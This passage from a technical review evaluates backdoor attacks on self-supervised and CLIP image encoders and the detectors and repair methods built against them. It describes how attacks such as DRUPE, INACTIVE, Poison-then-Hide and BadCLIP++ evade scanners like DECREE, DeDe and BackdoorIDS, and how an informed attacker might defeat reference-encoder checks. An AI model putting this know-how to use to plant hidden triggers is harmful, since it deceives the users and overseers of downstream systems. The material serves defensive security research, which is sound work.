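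Feng and colleagues concluded that an attacker would find it hard to evade DECREE while keeping a high success rate. Their results support this only for the attack they tested. A linear probe gives the same label to a whole region of embeddings, so an attacker doesn't need every triggered image to have the same embedding.

Tao, Wang and colleagues, who include several of DECREE's designers, present the DRUPE attack in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*. They noticed that BadEncoder's triggered embeddings are crowded together and far from clean ones. By their measure, the distance between triggered and clean embeddings was 0.1073, about 14 times the distance between two random sets of clean embeddings.

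DRUPE moves the embeddings of triggered images among the clean ones and spreads them over the region the target class occupies. Tao and colleagues report that this made triggered images about a third as similar to one another as in earlier attacks, with comparable attack success and accuracy on clean images. DECREE no longer detected the backdoor. The earlier adaptive attack therefore lost success at least partly because of its design, since DRUPE evaded DECREE without a similar loss.

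Scanning the classifiers built on DRUPE's encoders is also difficult. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests a classifier scanner called MMBD on five backdoored traffic-sign classifiers, with five runs on each. MMBD detected the backdoor in 4% of runs, and an improved version in 60%. The improved version missed the rest even though the classifiers performed the task that the attacker had targeted.

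### Triggers too faint to look like a patch

DECREE looks for a small patch, and in 2023 there was some reason to think this was enough. When Feng and colleagues ran BadEncoder with two faint, image-wide triggers from earlier attacks on classifiers, the attack success rate was about 10% for both, which is no better than chance with ten classes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, explain that a trigger fails if it resembles one of the alterations used in contrastive learning, such as a change of colour, because the encoder has already learned to ignore that alteration. Their attack, INACTIVE, uses a faint trigger that they optimised to differ from those alterations. Its average success rate was 99.09% across six combinations of training data and task, and 98.66% on Google's ImageNet encoder.

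DECREE missed INACTIVE in all six combinations, with scores from 0.15 to 0.39. Raising the threshold would catch some of these encoders but would probably also produce more false alarms, which are already a problem when backdoors are rare. Zhang and colleagues say DECREE fails because the trigger isn't a visible patch and because their training makes triggered images resemble ordinary ones inside the model.

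Poison-then-Hide is harder still to find at the time of download, because the attacker suppresses the backdoor before release. Jin and colleagues scanned ResNet-50 models before and after they fine-tuned them on aerial photographs:

| Detector | Clean models flagged | Backdoored, before fine-tuning | Backdoored, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DECREE | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

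Neural Cleanse's single success may have been luck, since the attacker's target class wasn't among the five it marked as most suspicious. Before fine-tuning, the trigger had almost no effect, so there was little for a scanner to find. After fine-tuning, the trigger usually worked, but both detectors searched for a compact patch and the trigger was a faint pattern over the whole image.

Five models are too few to show that DECREE never catches this attack, because a detector that caught one model in three would miss all five about 13% of the time. Still, a user couldn't rely on a pass from either detector.

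### CLIP-Inspector

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) searches for a different kind of pattern. Its detector is designed for prompt tuning, which adapts CLIP to a task without changing either encoder. In the version the paper studies, a provider trains a small extra network that uses each image to adjust the class descriptions. A dishonest provider can put a backdoor in that network, so that a trigger shifts the descriptions enough to make the attacker's class the best match. Because the encoders stay clean, a detector that examines only the image encoder, such as DECREE, cannot find this backdoor.

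CLIP-Inspector needs the model's weights, a list of the classes an attacker might target, and about 1,000 unlabelled images that don't belong to any of those classes. For each class $c$, it searches for a faint pattern $\delta$ that makes the images match $c$ better than any other class:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}s_k(x+\delta)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le \frac{4}{255}$$

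Here $D$ is the set of images and $s_k(x)$ is the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the description of class $k$. The limit means $\delta$ changes no pixel by more than 4 of 255 brightness levels, but $\delta$ may cover the whole image. If a class has a backdoor, the search quickly finds a pattern that works on most images. For other classes, it usually finds nothing that works well in the same number of steps. CLIP-Inspector combines the pattern's success rate with how easily the search found it, and flags the model if one class stands out.

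Jindal and colleagues built one clean model and four backdoored ones from each of ten sets of images. CLIP-Inspector caught 38 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse did no better than chance at ranking backdoored models above clean ones.

All three errors came from datasets with unfamiliar classes that the model classified poorly (aircraft types, textures and satellite images). The attacker's class stands out less when a model often confuses its classes anyway.

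One false alarm in ten clean models is a high rate for screening public models, though ten models are too few to measure the rate precisely. If one model in 1,000 were backdoored, a 10% false-alarm rate would mean that fewer than 1% of flagged models were backdoored. Jindal and colleagues recommend using known clean and backdoored models to set the threshold, and having a person review anything the detector flags.

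Jindal and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that makes the backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, and not to the close copies that CLIP-Inspector tends to find. This lowered the trigger's success rate from 99% to 64%. They count eight of the ten models as caught. They discount one detection because the reconstructed pattern worked less than half the time, but they seem to count another model with the same problem as a success, so seven may be fairer. As with DECREE, the detector's own designers ran this test, and someone else may find a way around it that weakens the trigger less.

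CLIP-Inspector was designed for prompt tuning, but it can also detect backdoors in the encoder itself, not only in the extra network. Jindal and colleagues fully fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to plant three different triggers, and CLIP-Inspector found the attacker's class each time. The test covered only three triggers, but it is more relevant than the main experiment to someone who downloads an encoder.

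### Repairing a model with the reconstructed pattern

CLIP-Inspector's pattern can also help remove the backdoor. The user adds the pattern to a small set of labelled images, keeps the correct labels, and trains the model a little further so that it learns to give the right answer despite the pattern. If the pattern affects the model in much the same way as the attacker's trigger, the trigger should stop working too.

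Jindal and colleagues compared this with other kinds of extra training. The attacks succeeded 84.4% of the time on average before repair.

| Images used for the extra training | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 64.6% |
| Images with a random pattern | 52.7% |
| Images with the pattern for a class the attacker didn't target | 47.0% |
| Images with the pattern for the flagged class | 6.1% |

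Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within a percentage point in every case. The comparison shows that most of the improvement came from finding the right pattern, not from the extra training. SSL-Cleanse also combines a trigger search with a repair step, but works on encoders without class labels.

Jin and colleagues adapted CLIP-Inspector to fully fine-tuned models and tested it on five CLIP models attacked with Poison-then-Hide, all of which it flagged. The attack success rate averaged about 60% after fine-tuning. Repair reduced it to 2.15%, about the rate expected from a trigger with no effect, and left accuracy almost unchanged at 95.07%.

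This is much better than DECREE's result on the same attack, although DECREE was tested on ResNet-50 models. CLIP-Inspector probably does better because it searches for a faint pattern across the whole image, and the Poison-then-Hide trigger is such a pattern. The match doesn't need to be exact, since the real trigger could change pixels by up to twice CLIP-Inspector's limit.

Jin and colleagues report this test only for attacked models, so their results don't include a false-alarm rate for fully fine-tuned CLIP. The high accuracy suggests they scanned the models after fine-tuning, when the backdoor was active. A user should therefore scan the finished classifier as well as the downloaded encoder.

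### Why the method is limited to CLIP

CLIP-Inspector needs a score for every class. CLIP can provide these scores once the user lists the class names, as in zero-shot classification. An encoder trained on images alone, such as DINOv3 or one made with SimCLR, has no classes to search through until somebody trains a classifier on its outputs.

Even with CLIP, the list of classes has to include the class the attacker targeted. A hospital that scans for its own diagnoses would learn little about a backdoor aimed at traffic signs. Scanning time also grows with the list, since each class needs its own search. Fifty classes take just under an hour on one high-end graphics processor, so a thousand would take most of a day.

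Once a user of DINOv3 has trained a classifier, the same search could be run with the classifier's scores in place of the similarities to text, but there is little evidence of how well it would work. Jin and colleagues also attacked DINOv2 and ResNet-50, but they report CLIP-Inspector's results only for CLIP and describe it as a specialised defence. Other classifiers might be easier to fool with faint patterns even without a backdoor, in which case the attacker's class would no longer stand out. Running the search on clean and backdoored DINOv2 classifiers would test this with fairly little compute.

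## Tests of detectors that examine each input

DECREE and CLIP-Inspector produce one result for a whole model. Other detectors run while the model is in use and check each incoming image for a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied this problem theoretically.

With a detector that examines each input, the traffic-sign firm can keep its encoder and set aside suspicious photographs without having to decide whether the encoder is backdoored. It also doesn't have to guess which class an attacker chose. The detector examines the real trigger, which DECREE has to search for.

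An input detector adds computation for every image and may raise a false alarm on any clean one. If a scanner wrongly flags 2% of clean encoders, most firms will never see a false alarm, but a detector that wrongly flags 2% of clean images loses one road sign in fifty. The firm also needs a plan for flagged images. A person can review a photograph uploaded to a website, but a moving car can't wait for a review.

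The firm can measure the detector's false-alarm rate by running it on its own clean photographs. It has no images with the attacker's trigger, so it has to rely on published experiments for the detection rate.

### DeDe: rebuilding the image from its embedding

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a decoder, a network that tries to turn an embedding back into the original image. The decoder learns how embeddings normally relate to images. If a trigger makes the encoder map a photograph of a cat to the embedding of an airplane, the decoder will produce something like an airplane or a blur, neither of which looks like the cat.

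An embedding holds too little detail to rebuild a picture, so the decoder also sees a few small patches of the image. The method hides about 90% of the image during training and 99% during testing, so that the test result depends mainly on the embedding. If $f$ is the encoder, $m(x)$ the visible part of image $x$, and $h$ the decoder, the error is

$$\ell(x)=\big\|x-h\big(f(x),\,m(x)\big)\big\|^2$$

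DeDe trains a decoder on unlabelled images, which don't have to come from the encoder's own training data, and leaves the encoder unchanged. It flags an image if the decoder's error on it is more than 1.5 times the average error in training. Training a decoder on 50,000 small images took just over 70 minutes on one graphics processor.

Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on three attacks against small encoders and two against CLIP. The CLIP attacks were Carlini and Terzis's poisoned captions and BadCLIP, which uses an optimised trigger. Half of the 10,000 test images carried a trigger. The table shows results for a decoder trained on the dataset the attacker used and for one trained on a different dataset, STL10.

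| Attack | Same dataset: triggered images caught | Same dataset: clean images flagged | STL10: triggered images caught | STL10: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1% | 6.9% | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| CTRL | 87.2% | 12.8% | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| DRUPE | 97.6% | 2.4% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Poisoned captions | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| BadCLIP | 85.0% | 14.9% | 72.1% | 27.9% |

The DRUPE result is the most encouraging because DECREE misses that attack. DRUPE hides triggered embeddings among clean ones, which defeats a search for embeddings that cluster tightly, but each triggered embedding still doesn't match its input image.

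The error rates are probably too optimistic, though. In nine of the ten settings, the two rates add up to 100%, apart from rounding. When half of the images carry a trigger, this happens if the threshold flags exactly half of all the images. The threshold therefore seems to fit the share of triggered images in the test set, which a real user wouldn't know. When only 1% of the images carried a trigger, DeDe still caught 81% to 100% of them, but it flagged about 19% of clean images in the CTRL and BadCLIP tests.

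Hou and colleagues also adjusted DeDe for CTRL by hiding less of each image and adding random noise to the decoder's training, to cover the unusual region where CTRL puts its embeddings. A user who doesn't know which attack to expect couldn't make these adjustments.

### DeDe against Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues tested DeDe on models they had attacked with Poison-then-Hide and then fine-tuned on aerial photographs. DeDe initially appeared to work well, cutting the attack success rate from 87% to 18% for ResNet-50 and from 53% to 7% for CLIP.

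But DeDe did this by rejecting most images, including 79% of clean images for ResNet-50 and 89% for CLIP. The backdoor still worked on 96% of the triggered images that DeDe let through for ResNet-50 and 66% for CLIP.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how many triggered images got through. For ResNet-50,

$$\frac{17.68\%}{95.56\%}\approx 18.5\%$$

of triggered images passed the filter, compared with 21.2% of clean ones. For CLIP, the shares were about 10.6% and 11.1%. A filter that threw away four images in five at random would have done almost as well, which agrees with Jin and colleagues' description of DeDe's ranking of images as near random.

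DeDe may have rejected so many clean images because aerial photographs are harder to reconstruct than the images used to train the decoder, so most of their errors exceeded the threshold. A higher threshold would fix this only if triggered images had larger errors than clean ones, but the two seem to have had similar errors here.

### BackdoorIDS: covering the image piece by piece

A user without suitable images for training a decoder needs a method that uses only the encoder and the incoming image. PatchProcessing, an early step in this direction, drops or shuffles patches of an image and checks whether the predicted label changes. It needs a classifier as well as an encoder, and it works poorly on convolutional networks, according to Huang and colleagues (a different team from the one that developed the neighbour filter for training data). Their method, BackdoorIDS, monitors the embedding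 instead of the label.

The detector relies on a working trigger dominating the embedding. In a triggered photograph of a cat, covering part of the cat barely changes the embedding, because the encoder responds almost entirely to the trigger. Covering enough of the trigger stops the backdoor from working, and the embedding jumps towards that of a partly hidden cat. In a clean photograph, many features contribute to the embedding, so it changes gradually as more of the image is covered.

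BackdoorIDS divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid and covers the 256 squares one at a time in random order. It computes an embedding at each step and uses the first three quarters of the sequence, because even a clean image's embedding changes sharply when almost nothing remains visible. It then calculates a distance $r$ from the first $k=5$ embeddings:

$$r=s\cdot\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} d_{ij}$$

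Here $d_{ij}$ is one minus the cosine similarity of embeddings $i$ and $j$, and $s$ is a constant. Huang and colleagues set $s$ to 5 for small encoders and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. DBSCAN, a standard clustering method, forms groups by linking embeddings that lie within $r$ of each other. BackdoorIDS flags the image if the embeddings form more than one group.

Suppose the first five embeddings of a clean photograph differ by 0.004 on average. With $s=50$, $r$ is 0.2, which is much larger than the steps that follow, so the sequence stays in one piece. For a triggered photograph, the first five might differ by only 0.0002, so $r$ is 0.01. A later jump of 0.3 exceeds $r$ and splits the sequence in two.

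Huang and colleagues compared BackdoorIDS with PatchProcessing and with DeDe, whose decoder they trained on STL10. Five per cent of the test images carried a trigger. Each cell gives the share of triggered images caught, then the share of clean images flagged.

| Attack and model | PatchProcessing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 84.3% / 22.7% | 89.0% / 18.5% | 95.8% / 17.4% |
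| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 74.7% / 25.1% | 69.9% / 20.9% | 82.8% / 19.2% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ResNet-50 | 63.1% / 31.8% | 70.2% / 25.3% | 93.1% / 28.4% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with vision transformer | 83.0% / 26.8% | 55.1% / 28.0% | 95.8% / 25.8% |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 41.0% / 27.5% | 7.0% / 29.7% | 97.0% / 23.8% |

BackdoorIDS caught the most triggered images in every test. DeDe did worse than in its designers' experiments, and in the BadVision test it flagged clean images about four times as often as triggered ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of rebuilding complex photographs. The BadVision test had only 100 triggered images, but the difference between the two flagging rates is too large to be due to chance.

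False alarms are a serious problem for all three methods. In the BadCLIP test with the vision transformer, BackdoorIDS flagged about 2,400 triggered images and 12,200 clean ones, so 84% of its alarms were false even though one image in twenty carried a trigger. With the same error rates, if one image in 10,000 carried a trigger, about one alarm in 2,700 would be true.

The DRUPE test used German traffic signs, so it is close to what the firm would face. Accuracy fell from 75% to 56% when every rejected clean sign was counted as an error. Few firms would accept that drop to protect against an attack that may never happen.

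The triggered signs that BackdoorIDS missed in that test were less dangerous than the detection rate alone implies, because the backdoor worked on only 49% of them, compared with 90% of those it caught. After filtering, the attack succeeded on about 8% of all triggered signs.

### Settings, speed and compressed images

Users can reduce false alarms by changing the settings. With an 8 by 8 grid, the false-alarm rate in the BadCLIP test with the vision transformer fell from 25.8% to 6.7%, while the detection rate fell from 95.8% to 86.4%. That trade-off looks better for most users. Increasing $s$ also reduces false alarms sharply at first, with little loss of detection. The firm can tune both settings on its own clean photographs to get few false alarms, but it has to trust that the detector will still catch whatever trigger an attacker uses.

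BackdoorIDS needs about 190 embeddings per image. It computed them in parallel on a high-end graphics processor and took 0.03 seconds per image for the small encoders, 0.2 seconds for CLIP and 3.2 seconds for LLaVA. LLaVA took 9.9 seconds to answer. For LLaVA, DeDe took one second per image, not counting the time to train its decoder, and PatchProcessing took 15 seconds. A delay of 0.2 seconds hardly matters for a photo website but could matter a lot in a car, which would also have a less powerful processor.

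JPEG compression can prevent BackdoorIDS from detecting a trigger. When Huang and colleagues saved the BadCLIP test images as JPEG files with a quality setting below 40 out of 100, detection failed completely for the vision transformer. They think heavy compression removes fine detail that the method depends on. Websites often compress pictures, so this could happen without any effort by the attacker. The failure matters only if the trigger still works after compression. For BadEncoder's white square, detection dropped slightly at a quality of 20, but the attack success rate didn't rise, because the trigger had begun to fail.

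### The Platonic Representation Defense: asking other encoders

Another approach, which takes more computation, is to run the image through other encoders and check whether they agree with the suspect one. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) bases this on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large encoders become more alike as they improve, even when different teams train them on different data. The paper measured how often pairs of encoders gave an image the same nearest neighbours and found substantial agreement. Untrained copies of the same networks showed almost none, so the agreement comes from training.

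Embeddings from different encoders can't be compared directly. They have different lengths, and the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth in another. Chen and colleagues therefore train a network to translate between them. By default, it takes the suspect encoder's embedding of an image and the embeddings from two trusted reference encoders, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2. It turns these into new vectors, $h^s$ for the suspect and $h^{r_1},\dots,h^{r_K}$ for the $K$ references, and calculates a disagreement score $E$ from

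$$-E=\alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(h^s,h^{r_k}\big)+\beta$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are also learned. Training uses only clean images. The network learns to give a low score to sets of embeddings that all come from the same image, and a high score to sets in which one or more come from a different image. A user then flags any image with a high score. The method needs no labels, no examples of triggers and no access to the suspect encoder's weights.

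Chen and colleagues tested the method on seven attacks against DINO, a self-supervised encoder, and two against CLIP. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC averaged 0.94 for DINO, ranging from 0.84 to 1.00, and 0.95 for CLIP.

A detector with an AUC of 0.94 can still flag many clean images. If the scores of clean and triggered images followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of triggered images would also flag about 29% of clean ones at an AUC of 0.94, and about 59% at 0.84. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that this method has the false-alarm problem too.

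### Correcting the embedding instead of rejecting the image

Chen and colleagues also offer an alternative to rejecting images. They train a second version of the network to remove noise from the suspect encoder's embeddings using the references. When an image arrives, this network moves the image's embedding step by step towards one that fits the references, and the user's classifier then works on the corrected embedding.

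For the seven attacks on DINO, the correction cut the average attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43%. The classifier labelled 66.49% of triggered images correctly, up from 0.60%, and its accuracy on clean images was 77.47%, slightly higher than without the defence. In the same comparison, DeDe also reduced the attack success rate, but most of the accuracy on clean images was lost. For the two attacks on CLIP, the correction reduced the success rate to zero.

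It worked less well against adversarial examples, which need no backdoor. After correction, the classifier still got 36% of these images wrong.

Detection requires running two extra encoders and a 12-layer network on each image. Correction takes more computation because it runs its network many times. A ten-step version used 36 runs of the network, and the default takes 20 steps. With only two steps, accuracy stayed high for one attack, but for another, accuracy on triggered images fell to 11.2%.

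A firm that already has two encoders it trusts could build its classifier on one of those and delete the suspect one. For ordinary photographs, that is probably the better choice. The defence makes more sense when the suspect encoder does something the references can't do as well, such as processing medical scans, or when replacing it would mean rebuilding a large system. But the references may handle medical scans too poorly to help with detection. The experiments used everyday images from ImageNet, so they don't show whether the defence works on scans.

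### What the proof covers

Chen and colleagues prove that their score should separate matched sets from mismatched ones. Let $Z$ be the suspect encoder's embedding and $R$ the references' embeddings. The ideal score is

$$E^*(z,r)=-\log p(z\mid r)$$

plus an optional term that depends only on the references and cancels out below. The score is low when $z$ is a likely embedding for an image that the references embed as $r$.

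For matched sets, the average score is the conditional entropy $H(Z\mid R)$, the uncertainty that remains about $Z$ once $R$ is known. For mismatched sets, in which $z$ comes from an unrelated image, the average is $H(Z)+D$, where $D$ is a divergence that can't be negative. The difference is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*]=I(Z;R)+D\;\ge\; I(Z;R)$$

The mutual information $I(Z;R)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid R)$ measures how much knowing the references reduces uncertainty about the suspect encoder's embedding. The more information the encoders share, the further apart the two averages must be.

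A second proposition uses this to bound the error rates. Suppose the averages differ by $\gamma$, and $\kappa$ limits how widely individual scores spread around them. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the rate of each kind of error is at most $e^{-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2}$. This bound is about 1% if $\gamma$ is six times $\kappa$, but 32% if it is three times $\kappa$.

Both proofs concern clean embeddings that belong to the wrong image. A triggered embedding differs because the attacker chooses it. It may lie where no clean embedding does, or it may be fairly plausible for the picture. Chen and colleagues conjecture that backdoors break the agreement between encoders, so the evidence for this claim is experimental.

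The difference matters most when the attacker's class resembles the true one. If a trigger makes an encoder represent a cat as an airplane, the references will disagree strongly. If it makes the encoder represent a 30 km/h sign as an 80 km/h sign, all the encoders still represent a round sign with a red border and a number, and the disagreement could be small. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its guarantee is an average over random pairs of images, and few random pairs are that similar.

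### Whether the references can be trusted

The method requires users to trust several reference encoders instead of one encoder, so the references need the same checks as any other downloaded model. MIMIC, a repair method, also needs a clean reference encoder.

Chen and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it and can corrupt some of its references. The four references were SigLIP 2, DINOv2, AIMv2 (which learns by predicting parts of its input) and VLM2Vec (which takes embeddings from a vision-language model). The table shows how often the attack succeeded after correction.

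| Corrupted references | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One, but not SigLIP 2 | 0% |
| SigLIP 2 only | 25.7% |
| Two, but not SigLIP 2 | 0% to 0.5% |
| SigLIP 2 and one other | 46.2% to 78.2% |
| All except SigLIP 2 | 3.9% |
| SigLIP 2 and two others | 67.9% to 96.0% |
| All four | 100% |

Corrupting SigLIP 2 alone did more damage than corrupting the other three together. The correction evidently relies heavily on SigLIP 2, so having four references gives much less protection than one might expect. When SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, the defence's two default references, were both corrupted, the attack succeeded 70.3% of the time even though the other two references were clean.

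An attacker might be able to corrupt several encoders without breaking into any system, by posting poisoned pictures on the web where more than one provider will collect them. If the suspect encoder and SigLIP 2 were both trained on the same false captions, both might treat a checkerboard as a banana. Their outputs for a triggered image would then match, and the detector would not flag it. An accidental trigger that is common on the web could cause the same failure.

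The experiments don't test this, because Chen and colleagues planted each backdoor by training an existing encoder further on a small poisoned dataset and left the references clean. Choosing references that were trained in different ways should help. For example, DINOv2 doesn't use captions, so a false caption can't affect it directly, although poisoned images might. The best references would also have separate training data, but a user who can't inspect the data has no good way to confirm that.

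The references can also be text. In one version, a vision-language model describes the image in a sentence, and the detector compares the suspect embedding with that description. But the vision-language model has its own image encoder, which may come from the same few providers.

### Attackers who know the defence

Hou and colleagues don't test an attack designed to evade DeDe. An attacker may not need one, because DeDe failed against Poison-then-Hide, which wasn't designed to evade it. Huang and colleagues call some of the triggers they tested adaptive because the attacker optimised them for the encoder, but those attackers knew nothing about BackdoorIDS.

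A dishonest provider could train the encoder against the detector, as Feng and colleagues did when they tested DECREE. BackdoorIDS relies on a sudden jump, so the natural test is a backdoor that fades gradually as more of the image is removed. Such a backdoor might well be weaker, but measuring how much weaker would require an experiment.

Chen and colleagues tested an informed attacker, but only one who corrupts the references. A provider who controls only the suspect encoder could download the public references and train the encoder so that its embeddings of triggered inputs disagree with them as little as possible. Each embedding would have to match the true picture closely enough to pass the detector and the target class closely enough to fool the classifier. These requirements conflict least when the two classes are similar, such as two speed limits, so a test should include similar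 classes.

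## Tests of methods that repair a suspect encoder

A firm that suspects its encoder has a backdoor can try to repair it without first proving that the backdoor exists. Repair means changing the weights so that the trigger stops working but the encoder still embeds ordinary images well. The methods differ mainly in whether the user needs clean images with captions, clean images alone, or an image on which the backdoor has already worked.

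### Clean images with captions

In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) first showed that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to repair a backdoored CLIP model. They added a trigger to 1,500 of the 3 million images in Conceptual Captions, with "banana" as the target class, and trained CLIP on the result. They then fine-tuned the model with the usual CLIP loss on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs. When the trigger was a small patch, the attack success rate fell only from 99.94% to 99.8%. The clean pairs never show the trigger, so the loss doesn't penalise the link between the patch and captions about bananas.

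CleanCLIP fine-tunes on the same clean pairs but adds a second loss:

$$L=\lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{within}}$$

The first term matches images to captions as before. The second applies SimCLR's matching task within each kind of data, matching images to their altered copies and captions to their reworded versions. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two terms.

The backdoor exists because poisoned captions taught the encoder to embed all triggered photographs close together, whatever else they showed. The added loss ignores captions and trains the encoder to distinguish images by their content. As the image features change, the patch affects them much less. A photograph and its triggered copy had an average cosine similarity of about 0.19 in the poisoned model, compared with 0.80 in a clean model. CleanCLIP raised the poisoned model's similarity to about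 0.72.

The table gives the attack success rate, then zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

| Trigger | Before repair | Usual CLIP loss | Added loss alone | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.9% / 19.1% | 99.8% / 18.5% | 0.9% / 13.1% | 10.5% / 18.1% |
| Faint overlay | 99.5% / 18.3% | 99.0% / 17.8% | 0.5% / 11.1% | 9.8% / 18.1% |
| Slight warping | 99.2% / 18.8% | 98.0% / 17.9% | 0.02% / 12.8% | 0.1% / 18.7% |
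| Patch, truthful captions | 83.6% / 19.3% | 70.1% / 18.4% | 0.9% / 13.4% | 11.1% / 19.0% |

The added loss accounts for nearly all of the repair, but used alone, it weakens the encoder's ability to match images with captions. The repair also depends on clean data. When Bansal and colleagues trained with both losses from the start on the poisoned data, three of the four triggers still worked at least 88% of the time.

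A user needs a lot of suitable data. With 50,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still worked on half of the test images. With 100,000 pairs from two other collections of captioned images, the attack's average success rate fell below 10%, but the model's accuracy dropped from about 19% to 15%. Bansal and colleagues call this decline minor, although it is about a fifth of the model's accuracy.

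The CleanCLIP paper also reports a more realistic test on a backdoored version of OpenAI's CLIP. Using 250,000 clean image-text pairs, CleanCLIP cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17%, while accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. A 17% success rate would still be useful to an attacker who can try a trigger more than once.

Users with labelled images may do better. Fine-tuning the image encoder of the small poisoned models on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs reduced all four success rates to 0.17% or less. With 5,000 photographs the patch also stopped working, but the resulting classifier was only 12% accurate.

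### BadCLIP and later attacks on CLIP

CleanCLIP's tests used triggers that were not designed to survive it. In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to build a trigger that would resist both detection and fine-tuning defences by optimising it so that its embedding lay close to the target class. Such a trigger probably requires smaller changes to the encoder, so clean fine-tuning has less to undo.

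Its successor, *BadCLIP++*, also changes how the attacker trains the model. It keeps the triggered embeddings in a tight cluster and steers the weights towards a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect. Further training can then change the weights somewhat without breaking the backdoor. The attack is designed to withstand CleanCLIP and similar methods, and its success rate stayed above 99.90% under nineteen defences. An attacker must control the training to do this, so the result is more relevant to dishonest providers and republishers than to web contributors.

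Backdoored encoders are unusually sensitive to disturbances that resemble their trigger, and *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to repair them without having to identify the trigger or the target class. It applies small patches, which best expose backdoors triggered by a patch, and faint changes to the whole image, which best expose backdoors whose trigger is spread across the image. GARD reduced the success rate of six attacks to below 1% on two versions of CLIP's image encoder. CleanCLIP also looked strong until somebody designed an attack against it, so GARD's result, which dates from November 2026, may not last.

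### Clean images without captions

In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) propose MIMIC, which replaces the suspect encoder instead of cleaning its weights. They train a new encoder, starting from random weights, to imitate the suspect one on a small set of clean images. They hope the new encoder will learn the useful behaviour without encountering the trigger that activates the backdoor.

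Imitation alone isn't safe. When the new encoder only copied the suspect encoder's embeddings, the backdoor still worked 69% of the time, even though the method had used clean images. MIMIC therefore also compares where the two encoders respond most strongly within each image, layer by layer. If $F$ is the suspect encoder and $F'$ the new one, the loss is

$$L=d\big(F(x),F'(x)\big)+\lambda_1 L_{\text{con}}+\lambda_2\sum_{l}\beta_l\,\big\|a_l(x)-a'_l(x)\big\|$$

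Here $d$ is cosine distance, $L_{\text{con}}$ is the usual contrastive loss, and $a_l$ and $a'_l$ are maps of the two encoders' responses at layer $l$. The weight $\beta_l$ sets how closely the new encoder must copy that layer. MIMIC estimates the mutual information between each layer's output and the final embedding, and gives larger weights to layers where this is higher.

Han and colleagues prove that this shared information never decreases from one layer to the next, so the last layers get the most weight. But the proof also applies to triggered images, so it can't show that useful behaviour and the backdoor are in different layers. Their measurements are better evidence, since the shared information stayed negligible for triggered images. However, an attack that gives all triggered images nearly the same embedding would produce that result even if they were in the same layers, because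 a nearly constant embedding has little information to share. The separation might be weaker for DRUPE, which spreads those embeddings out.

The tests used small ResNet-18 encoders and 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training set. Against BadEncoder, MIMIC cut the attack's average success rate across six combinations of training data and task from 97.7% to 8.1%, while average accuracy rose slightly, from 76.3% to 76.8%. Accuracy rose by about seven points in the two tests on house numbers but fell by two to four points in the other four. Against Saha and colleagues' coloured-square attack (here with a white square), MIMIC cut the success rate from 50.7% to 9.8%.

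Users who repair an encoder on suspicion alone also need to know how MIMIC affects a clean one. Han and colleagues report that repairing a clean encoder lowered its accuracy on traffic signs from 82.42% to 81.33%. But all three accuracies they give for repaired clean encoders match those for repaired backdoored encoders to the second decimal place. Separate experiments are unlikely to produce these matches, so MIMIC's effect on clean encoders is still uncertain.

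In the same BadEncoder tests, Han and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by training the encoder to stop responding to the pattern that DECREE finds, but the attack still had an average success rate of 78.1%. A pattern can reveal a backdoor but differ too much from the real trigger to help remove it.

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *SSL-Cleanse*, search for a better pattern. Their method needs unlabelled images, about 10% as many as the encoder's training set in the main tests, and works in four steps:

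1. It embeds the images and sorts them into clusters, which stand in for the unknown classes.
2. For each cluster, it searches for a pattern that moves other images into that cluster. It runs the search twice, once for a pattern that covers a small area and once for a faint one.
3. It flags the encoder if one cluster's pattern is unusually small or faint compared with the rest.
4. It trains a copy of the encoder to give an image carrying that pattern the embedding that the original encoder gives the same image without it.

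Zheng and colleagues tested this on the coloured-square attack and CTRL, both of which DECREE had missed. Repair reduced the attacks' success rates from between 32% and 82%, depending on the dataset and training method, to below 2% in every case. It also lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. For encoders trained on a hundred ImageNet categories, detection took about 20 minutes and repair took 7.

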